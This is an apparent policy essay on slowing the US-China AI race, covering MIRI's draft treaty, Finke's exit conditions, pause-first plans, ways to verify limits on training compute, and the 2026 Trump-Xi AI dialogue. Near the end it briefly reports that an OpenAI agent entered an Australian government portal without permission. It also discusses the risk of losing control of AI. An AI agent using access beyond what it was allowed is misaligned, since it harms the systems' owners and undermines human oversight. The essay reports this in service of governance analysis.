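Nobody knows how likely a war is, and Patell and Guest note that researchers' estimates vary widely, with Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a project, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and it argues that a state would be most likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

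Throttling could bring that moment closer. *Before parity* warns that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has to sabotage. Suppose that, in the bargaining example, Beijing values an attack on American AI projects at 15 points. If throttling leaves it with 20 points, it would rather accept the throttling than attack. If Washington throttles harder and leaves it with 10, Beijing does better by attacking, so the extra pressure raises the risk of war and hardly improves the terms.

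## A draft treaty to halt the race, and the plan to pause first

The main alternative to keeping a lead over China is for everyone to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training more capable general-purpose models but allow people to keep using existing ones. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with losing control of AI. They want the halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades.

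They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, a company elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. So their treaty has to cover the whole world.

### Two governments with vetoes

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. The council would decide by consensus, so either government could block any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director-general could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

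Other countries would have little say but a strong reason to join, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

China would get an equal veto and an end to a race that it is losing. The United States would give up the chance to extend its lead, which the authors list among the costs. But American companies would keep their existing models, so China would still have the weaker ones. That may not matter much to Beijing if it cares mainly about what happens after superintelligence, but it might ask for more if it cares about the AI its companies and armed forces can use over the next ten years.

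### The limits on training

The treaty sets its limits in floating-point operations. It treats any further training of an existing model as post-training, which has a lower limit.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Above 10^22 FLOP but within those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
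| Below 10^22 FLOP | Needs no approval |

These limits are stricter than a freeze at today's level. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the limit for a new model. The authors set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, and because better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computation. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

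### Registering and concentrating the chips

Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, register it, and move it into a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely.

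Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would have to register anything. At half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, they perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. A run of 10^22 FLOP would therefore take them

10^22 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take two years. Someone with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could thus do a run that should have had approval, but would need great patience to do a banned one.

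Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. The council could cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile enough chips to leave the treaty and race ahead.

### Limits on research

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued, in about two and a half years one H100 could do training that takes about 16 today. The limit on clusters would then have to cover single chips, and eventually ordinary computers.

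The treaty therefore restricts research into better AI chips, better ways of training general-purpose models, and ways of training them across many small clusters. Applied work in fields such as medicine and climate science could continue, provided it did not make AI more capable in general. Each country would police its own researchers, and American and Chinese officials could interview them and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such oversight conceivable. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a new kind of AI without anyone noticing.

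This part of the draft is now out of date. In August 2025 the authors thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much, so they concentrated on training. Amodei now says that AI is doing more of the work of building its successors. Under the treaty, a company could still run a permitted model in a registered data centre, and that model might do forbidden research. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor what people used models for, as well as whether they trained new ones. The authors say such monitoring would require more invasive controls and might become impossible if AI advanced much further before a treaty took effect.

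### From a question to an air strike

The treaty has a graded response to suspected violations:

1. A country raises a concern. The accused must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days.
2. If that fails, the council can order a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host must allow access within 24 hours and may face up to 20 such inspections a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions.
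4. Countries can impose sanctions, restrict assets, ban visas and appeal to the UN Security Council.
5. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence can take "protective actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

A country taking protective action would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The others would promise not to retaliate if the action was measured, and the council would review it afterwards.

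This could work against a third country if Washington and Beijing agreed, but it would work much less well between the two of them. The council needs consensus to order an inspection or find a violation, so either country could block both when it was the accused. Excluding the accused from the vote would leave the accuser as the only judge, at least until the council had more members.

That leaves the last step, which any member can take on its own judgement. In a dispute between the two main parties, the treaty therefore relies on much the same threat as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The registers and routine monitoring should at least give each side better evidence than spies could. But either government would very likely retaliate if the other bombed its data centres, whatever it had signed.

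### When a freeze would end

The draft treaty has no end date. The authors suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, governments can control misuse, and a globally monitored project exists to continue development cautiously. The council would decide whether these conditions had been met, so either Washington or Beijing could maintain the freeze indefinitely.

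A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. But it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and the remaining members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Withdrawal would therefore suit only a country that had given up on advanced AI, and such a country would be unlikely to want to leave.

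Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how such agreements should end. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defined the conditions under which it would have done its job. Most of their exit clauses deal with a country that wants to leave early. The paper grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training, mainly by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can verify them, and how much freedom they leave each government:

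| What would relax the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| One country's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
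| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not graded | Not graded | High |

Progress in safety and preparedness is the condition for ending the freeze that best tracks the danger, but somebody has to judge it. A panel of experts might be more or less cautious than the governments that appointed it, and those governments would see its decision as a loss of control. A fixed date avoids that dispute, but companies could spend the final year preparing to race again. An absence of incidents is easy to measure, but someone who wanted the freeze to continue could cause an incident. A few years without incidents under restrictions would also be weak evidence of what would happen once the restrictions were lifted.

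A freeze that governments cannot leave could be harder to sign, because they may change their minds about AI quickly. If a treaty does not mention withdrawal, international law generally does not allow it unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A government that joins and later wants to leave may cheat instead, which is worse for the others than an announced withdrawal because they get no warning. The temptation to cheat would be strong under Finke's assumptions that the parties could not switch off each other's chips and that a cheat would lose mainly its reputation.

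Finke's solution is a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, subject to approval by the member governments. The conditions would cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the governments could not agree, they could extend the freeze by two years or let it end. This resembles the ozone treaties, in which countries first agreed to do research and set binding limits two years later, except that Finke would impose limits from the start.

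The two proposals differ most in what happens if governments cannot agree, since the freeze continues under MIRI's draft but eventually ends under Finke's. A government that expected to win a renewed race could therefore reject every condition Finke's organisation proposed and wait for the agreement to expire. Under MIRI's draft, a government that expected to lose could refuse to lift the freeze even after researchers had made AI safe. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI thinks, I would rather risk a freeze that lasts too long, but governments are more likely to sign an agreement that expires.

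Finke would also let a country leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could respond before the outsider overtook them. But four months is very little warning if the United States or China leaves, because each already has the data centres and only needs to change what they run.

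### Pausing before the negotiations

MIRI outlines six stages for its treaty, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. The United States and China would begin with transparency: a joint declaration, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, limited disclosures about chips, and research on verification. They would then set up secure channels, confidentially disclose their most consequential AI systems each year, and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate limits and test ways to check them, and the treaty would take effect in the fourth. The last two stages would be solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it.

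These early steps are easy to accept, and earlier arms control often developed this way. But nobody has to stop training until the fourth stage. The authors note that the 1991 START treaty on strategic nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. They also warn that chips spread to more places the longer a deal is delayed, and that monitoring may become infeasible.

The AI Futures Project would pause before negotiating. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The US government would then try very hard to negotiate either MIRI's treaty or the group's own proposal, Plan A. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing to China, while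 the US government tried to slow China down.

Plan A comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a review, the blog Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal. The plan is less strict than MIRI's treaty because companies in several countries would keep improving their models, slowly and under joint regulation. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August, recommends that any American pacing rules become international as early as possible.

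### Where Amodei disagrees

Lifland and Amodei agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both expect very powerful AI within a few years if nobody intervenes, and both think that using AI to do AI research could make progress much faster. Lifland's fallback plan also shows that he does not want China to win.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety needs. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, and says his company would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland expects alignment to take many years.

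Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A would spread development over "maybe a decade or so". MIRI's authors think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want a treaty that could last for decades. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. He is scathing about Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research. If six more generations of Claude remain after recursive self-improvement takes off, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would add 84 days in total.

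Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to use the American lead. Amodei would use it to slow development at home, while Lifland would risk some of it to find out whether China will stop too. If making AI safe takes ten years, finding out whether a treaty is possible is much more useful than protecting a six-month lead.

Amodei considers a lasting global pause very unlikely. Lifland can propose pausing first without being confident of China's agreement, because under his plan the United States would resume development if China didn't agree. The plan depends on the United States noticing in time that the talks have failed.

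Neither side has strong evidence about how long alignment will take. MIRI argues for preparing a long halt because leaders can always shorten it later. That argument is good under most rules, but MIRI's own treaty would require both governments to agree to shorten the halt.

### Whether a pause shows resolve or wastes leverage

In the payoff tables, China's best response to an American pause is to pause too if the chance of catastrophe is 20%, but to race if it is 5%. Pausing first would therefore be an excellent move if Beijing already took the danger seriously. If it didn't, the United States would find that out while giving China time to gain on it.

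A pause might also persuade Beijing that Washington takes the risks of AI seriously, since giving up months of progress on its most valuable technology would be more convincing than speeches. But the Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China might suspect a trick, particularly if Washington tightened its chip controls at the same time.

Salib and Simon Goldstein's plan depends on making China worse off without a deal. A pause by the United States alone improves China's position without a deal, because China catches up while the United States waits. In the earlier bargaining example, no deal was possible if a throttled China thought there was only a one in four chance that Washington would keep its promises.

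Suppose a pause of several months lowers the value of no deal to Washington from 60 to 50 and raises it for Beijing from 20 to 30. Suppose it also raises Beijing's trust from one in four to three in four. Beijing would now accept a share of

10 + (30 − 10)/0.75 ≈ 37,

and Washington would give up to 50, so a deal is possible, though on worse terms for Washington. If the pause does not increase trust at all, Beijing needs a share of 90, and the two are further apart than before. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends almost entirely on how much trust it bought.

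The pause would shorten America's lead in models but need not use up all its leverage, because the United States would still have far more chips than China and could restart with more computing power. Time is the greater difficulty, because if the lead is six months and a treaty takes years, China has to agree to some interim restraint within the first few months. Otherwise the United States must resume development before the treaty negotiations have made much progress.

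### How the treaty could fail

Scher and colleagues say the main threats to their treaty are countries that never join and members that run secret projects. They do not claim to know how well inspections and sanctions would stop either. If leaders suspected a secret project, they might have to choose between trusting the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence first.

Because the treaty leaves AI chips in existence, a country that broke it openly might also succeed before others could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could add a decade or more to the time that country would need. The authors rejected this because people would lose today's AI. They also worry that a new kind of AI might need far fewer chips, and they admit that the political will for the treaty does not exist. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, also judged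 a sweeping agreement unlikely, though he saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

The treaty would give a great deal of power to the governments enforcing it, which would track chips and researchers and decide what kinds of science were legal. Its drafters reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling superintelligence, with little public oversight. That is a strong answer if superintelligence is coming soon and its builders can control it. But the treaty would not remove the danger Amodei worries about most, because China could go on using existing models for surveillance and would have an international mandate to monitor its own scientists.

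The benefits lost depend heavily on the version of the plan. A halt of several decades could delay many cures, even with exceptions for medical AI. Plan A would give up much less. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy still grows extremely fast in that scenario, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. These are its authors' guesses, but they suggest that even a ten-year slowdown could feel very fast to the people living through it.

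## Verifying a limit on AI training

The size of a training run is probably the simplest thing to check of all those a deal could limit. Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody in either country may train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. (This cap is an example, a hundred times higher than MIRI's limit for new models.) The cap would have to count all the training a model had ever received. Otherwise a company could stop just below it and continue in a new run.

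Inspectors would have to establish that each side had declared all its AI chips, that the chips were used only as their owners said, and that no declared training run exceeded the cap. A side could cheat by evading just one of these checks. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part.

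### How large a forbidden run would be

In training, a chip such as Nvidia's H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes

10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 2.9 million chip-days. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which gives these figures:

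| Size of run (FLOP) | Chip-days | Chips to finish in 100 days | Power | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2.9 million | 29,000 | 38 megawatts | 500 years |
| 10^25 | 290,000 | 2,900 | 3.8 megawatts | 50 years |
| 10^24 | 29,000 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | 5 years |
| 10^21 | 29 | Fewer than 1 | Under 1 kilowatt | 2 days |

(The earlier calculation for MIRI's treaty gave two years for a run of 10^24 on 16 chips, because it assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic.)

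A training run of 10^26 operations uses as much electricity as about 35,000 American homes, while the chips for a run of 10^24 would fit in one room.

### Counting the chips

The most advanced AI chips come from fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it to a data centre and check later whether it was still there. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start such inspections immediately if they wanted to. The inspections would reveal who owned the chips and where they were, which Baker and colleagues consider less sensitive than what the chips were doing. Military sites are an exception, so Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centres in them.

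Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. If a state secretly removes a fraction f of its declared chips and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a state has declared a million chips and removes 29,000 for a forbidden run, inspectors who check 100 chips have a 95% chance of noticing. If it removes only 16, they would have to check more than 150,000 for the same chance. The method also needs an identifier on each chip that nobody can copy to another, and an ordinary serial number is not secure enough.

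Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem, because nobody has kept a central record of them. SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling implies that roughly a million restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, enough for about 35 forbidden training runs at once. Under the agreement Beijing would have to admit to having them, and it would be more likely to do so if Washington promised not to demand them back.

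Chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would show that a chip had left the country, though not that it had moved within a city. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a system would take two to four years. The hard part is protecting the secret key that identifies each chip, since anyone who extracted it could make another chip answer in its place.

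### Searching for undeclared sites

Satellites can photograph a large data centre or detect its heat, and analysts can look for unusual electricity use. These methods exist today and don't require the other country to let anyone in or hand over secrets.

But a site that uses 38 megawatts does not stand out much. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data centres do not do AI work. Satellite images are unlikely to show which ones do. Scher and Thiergart think a search might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips, but a forbidden run needs only 29,000. So they would concentrate on tracking chips, and Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement. The images would still help inspectors decide which buildings to ask to visit.

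### Accounting for the chips' time

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. Training and answering users' questions both consist of ordinary arithmetic, so inspectors would try to account for enough of the chips' time that too little remained for a forbidden training run.

To verify a limit on training, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the available chip time. A million chips provide 100 million chip-days in 100 days, and a training run of 10^26 operations needs 2.9 million chip-days. If inspectors could account for only 95% of the time, the remaining 5% would be more than enough for such a run. They would have to account for over 97%, or over 99% if the cheat spread the run over a year.

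The same error also matters more in the country with more chips. Suppose China has a million chips and the United States has 11 million, the ratio in the estimate Anthropic cites. If inspectors account for 99% of chip time in each country over 100 days, the remaining 1% is enough for a run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in China, which is within the cap, and 3.8 × 10^26 in the United States, which is almost four times the cap. Beijing would therefore have good reason to demand stricter inspections in America than it accepted at home.

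Inspectors can check a company's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The company saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose a few of these intervals at random. For each one, they start from the copy saved at the beginning, train it with the same code and data, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. This takes much less computing power than the original run because they repeat only a small part of it.

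However, this exposes the model, the code and the data, which are the company's most valuable secrets. The check would have to take place in a data centre that both governments trusted to release only the verdict. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs one to five years of development. It also leaves room for cheating, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A declared run of 10^25 FLOP might take 1.5 × 10^25, and a company could exaggerate the repetition to hide other work.

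### Sensors and devices on the chips

Power sensors reveal much less about a company's work. Training usually draws power in a different pattern from answering questions, but a state could probably disguise training by accepting a slower run. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code of a permitted task once while they record its power use and network traffic. Afterwards the inspectors would monitor only those measurements, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Baker and colleagues think that sorting work into broad types is too crude to verify most rules, but that sensors could help check the total amount of computation.

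Devices that intercept the data passing between chips would provide stronger evidence. They could also be very effective for spying, so both sides would have to examine the design and take some devices apart. The most thorough version needs changes to the hardware around the chips and might require millions of devices.

The chips could also keep a signed record of their work, or stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence. These mechanisms would give inspectors the most complete view, though in principle inspectors would learn only whether the owner had complied. Part of the technology exists. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined using "confidential computing", which lets an approved program examine secret data without showing it to either party.

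But Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could resist tampering by a government that physically held them. Fixing the security flaws might mean replacing the chips, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A cheaper approach is to seal each existing chip or server in a box with a separate, simpler processor, which monitors the hardware and disables it if anyone tampers with the box. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developing a basic version would take one to two years, and that making and installing the boxes would take about another year.

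They are most hopeful about a simpler measure, which is to let chips communicate quickly only within groups of, say, 128. A few dozen to a few hundred connected chips are enough to run a finished model, but a group of 128 would take 62 years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing any code, and most of the equipment already exists. However, the slow connections between groups might also prevent legitimate work with images or video. The measure also wouldn't enforce MIRI's much lower limit, since 128 chips could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in under eight months.

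### The people who know

A large training project is hard to keep secret because many people work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%, compared with 18% for 20 people. The 1% figure is invented, and a state could choose loyal staff and threaten their families, but the calculation shows why cheating is riskier with a large project.

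Whistleblower schemes and interviews need no new technology, and inspectors could agree in advance to ask only about compliance. Intelligence agencies can also look for violations without the other side's permission, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing how they got it. All these methods will become less effective as AI does more of the work and fewer people need to know about it.

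AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes much further and proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, code and computing records, question staff, and walk around the data centres. Companies already keep most of these records, so governments could begin without waiting for better chips or sensors. Inspectors would compare the chips they saw with chipmakers' sales records to look for hidden projects.

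One objection is that verification would reveal each country's trade secrets to its rival. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily. That is partly fair, but an inspector who can read everything is more damaging than a spy who steals some secrets. The country with better methods also loses more. If the United States used its lead to get such a deal, verification would give away part of that lead, and China would keep what it had learned even if the deal collapsed.

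### What is ready

Most of the times in this table are estimates by Scher and Thiergart, who have low confidence in most of them and assume that governments treat the problem as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after 9/11.

| Method | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with spot checks | Missing or extra chips | Owners and locations | Under 1 year |
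| Inspection of chip factories | Unreported production | Output and some chip designs | Under 1 year |
| Satellites and power records | Some large undeclared sites | Little that is secret | Available now |
| Chips that report their location | Chips moved a long way | Rough location | 2–4 years |
| Limits on connections between chips | Changes that would allow a large run | Layout of the network | Under 1 year |
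| Power and network sensors | Large undeclared uses of known chips | From very little to the data itself | 1–3 years for sensors; longer for the best network devices |
| Secure devices that monitor chips | Nearly any forbidden use of those chips | Little, if the security holds | 2–5 years |
| Re-running samples of work | False accounts of training | Code, data and models, inside a trusted site | 1–5 years |
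| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects with many staff | Whatever the staff disclose | Available now |
| National intelligence | Potentially any breach | Whatever the agency finds | Available now |

The two surveys broadly agree that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence are usable now, and that the most private technical methods need serious development. They disagree more about what to rely on in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart believe that letting inspectors into data centres can often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could get around inspections and cameras if these were the only safeguards, and that nobody knows how well the methods based on people would work. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), all of these methods face a conflict between openness and security, and the difficulty of proving that something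 is not happening.

Little of the necessary development seems to have happened since. In August 2026 IFP found that none of the technical methods was mature and that barely 50 people in the world were working on them. IFP proposes a competition in which teams run small AI clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching others who cheat. This would be a good test, because a method that works with a cooperative company may fail against a hostile state.

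IFP also warns that without better technology, pacing AI could turn into pausing it. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power much more easily than that it is doing only permitted research, so a complete halt is easier to verify than the slowdown Amodei wants. Methods that need two to five years would also arrive too late for a country with a lead of several months.

With today's methods, a training run of 10^26 operations would be fairly easy to notice if it took place at a known site, used newly made chips or involved hundreds of people, so the probability of detection in the compliance inequality could be high. That probability would be much lower for a small, loyal team using unregistered chips, and lower still if the run needed only a few hundred chips.

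### Why the cap gets weaker

Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap. The threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier comes from a 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart use. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take about 10^24 in a little over four years, or 290 chips instead of 29,000. If the rate is now tenfold a year, which is possible given how much AI progress has accelerated, the same reduction would take only two years.

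The electricity needed falls even faster, because each new generation of chips does more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Combined with the threefold annual gain from algorithms, it would reduce the power needed from 38 megawatts to 1.6 megawatts in two years.

Governments could lower the cap each year, but inspectors would then have to monitor more and smaller sites. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They would use the delay to understand the newest models and prepare defences before their abilities spread, which is much less than MIRI wants from a treaty.

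A company can also spread training over several sites, as Google did with its early Gemini models. If spreading out a forbidden run required 30% more computing, the figure Scher and Thiergart use in an example, eight sites with about 5,000 chips each could finish it in 100 days. Each site would need only about 6 megawatts. An agreement that covered only giant data centres would miss them, so inspectors might have to monitor sites with only a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Tracking chips from the factory would still work, however many buildings they end up in.

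Chips for running finished models create another gap, since most can also train new ones. Manufacturers might be able to design chips that are very bad at training, but Scher and Thiergart estimate this would take one to four years. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* lists three ways to be confident that chips declared for running models were not being used to train them. Inspectors would have to account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recheck outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden data could leave. Its author knew of no prototype that could do any of these.

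The cap also does not stop research by people or finished models, and some of that research needs very little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Eight H100s can do 10^21 FLOP in less than four days. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small.

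### Checking research

Scher's paper, published in June 2026, lists 28 methods that could help enforce limits on research. He relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Governments could offer whistleblowers rewards, as the American financial regulator does, and asylum for their families. They could also use undercover operations and international search warrants. The treaty banning chemical weapons already allows short-notice inspections that a country cannot refuse, but nobody has ever used them.

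Scher favours automated checks for companies that declare their work. An AI model could scan all of a company's code and alert inspectors only if it found something suspicious. Another could monitor what people asked the company's models to do. Full-time auditors could also work at the company, much as the US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. Both sides would have to trust the AI models doing the checking, which is difficult when a user may try to trick them.

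Perhaps the most useful idea is to inspect large training runs for new methods. A secret group might discover a better algorithm with eight chips, but it would probably need a large data centre to get the full benefit. If inspectors monitored all the large data centres, they could notice when someone used an unpublished and undeclared algorithm. The group could still use its algorithm on hidden chips, but only for smaller runs.

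Scher guesses that making the research illegal would reduce the effort people put into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, then at 10% algorithms would improve by about 12% a year instead of threefold, and the computing power a model needs would take about 42 years to fall a hundredfold, rather than four. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers would work on the most promising ideas. Still, limits on research could make a cap last much longer, even if inspectors catch only some of the violations.

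Those limits would also require monitoring scientists, including through software on their computers and possibly lie-detector tests. Scher warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Counting chips in a data centre carries much less of that danger, which is a good reason to rely on it as far as possible.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI that can do research on its own would make it much worse. At present a hidden project needs both chips and experts, and the experts may reveal it. If AI could replace the experts, the project would need only chips. A government that wants verifiable limits on research therefore has a strong reason to negotiate them before that happens.

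## What the United States and China said and agreed in 2026

By the end of November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times that year. Their governments had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents, but not to slow AI down. American officials also described more ambitious promises, but the only evidence for them is those officials' spoken remarks.

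### The September state visit

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to start new AI safety talks, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

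Neither government had welcomed the idea of a slowdown. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help America. These accusations contradict each other less than they seem to, because Trump was objecting to limits on American companies and Beijing was objecting to an essay that asked Washington to cut off China's access to chips. A slowdown by both countries would partly answer each complaint, though Beijing could still object that it preserved the American lead.

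Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), contains almost the same passage but uses the term "AI".

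The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

### What the incident channel could do

In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

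A channel between the two governments could still be useful. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. If an American company's agent did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had ordered it. Washington could call and explain that a company had lost control of a model, but a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. The call would be much more convincing if it came before Beijing had noticed anything.

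In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The two countries would also share methods of testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could matter more in the long run, because two governments that measure a dangerous ability in the same way could later agree on a threshold for it. But the two countries were still establishing the dialogue, according to Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026).

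### Shenzhen in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

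A longer Xinhua report in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation. The two sides also agreed to write an action plan for their relationship. Neither report mentions the incident channel or the AI dialogue, whose next exchange was due that month.

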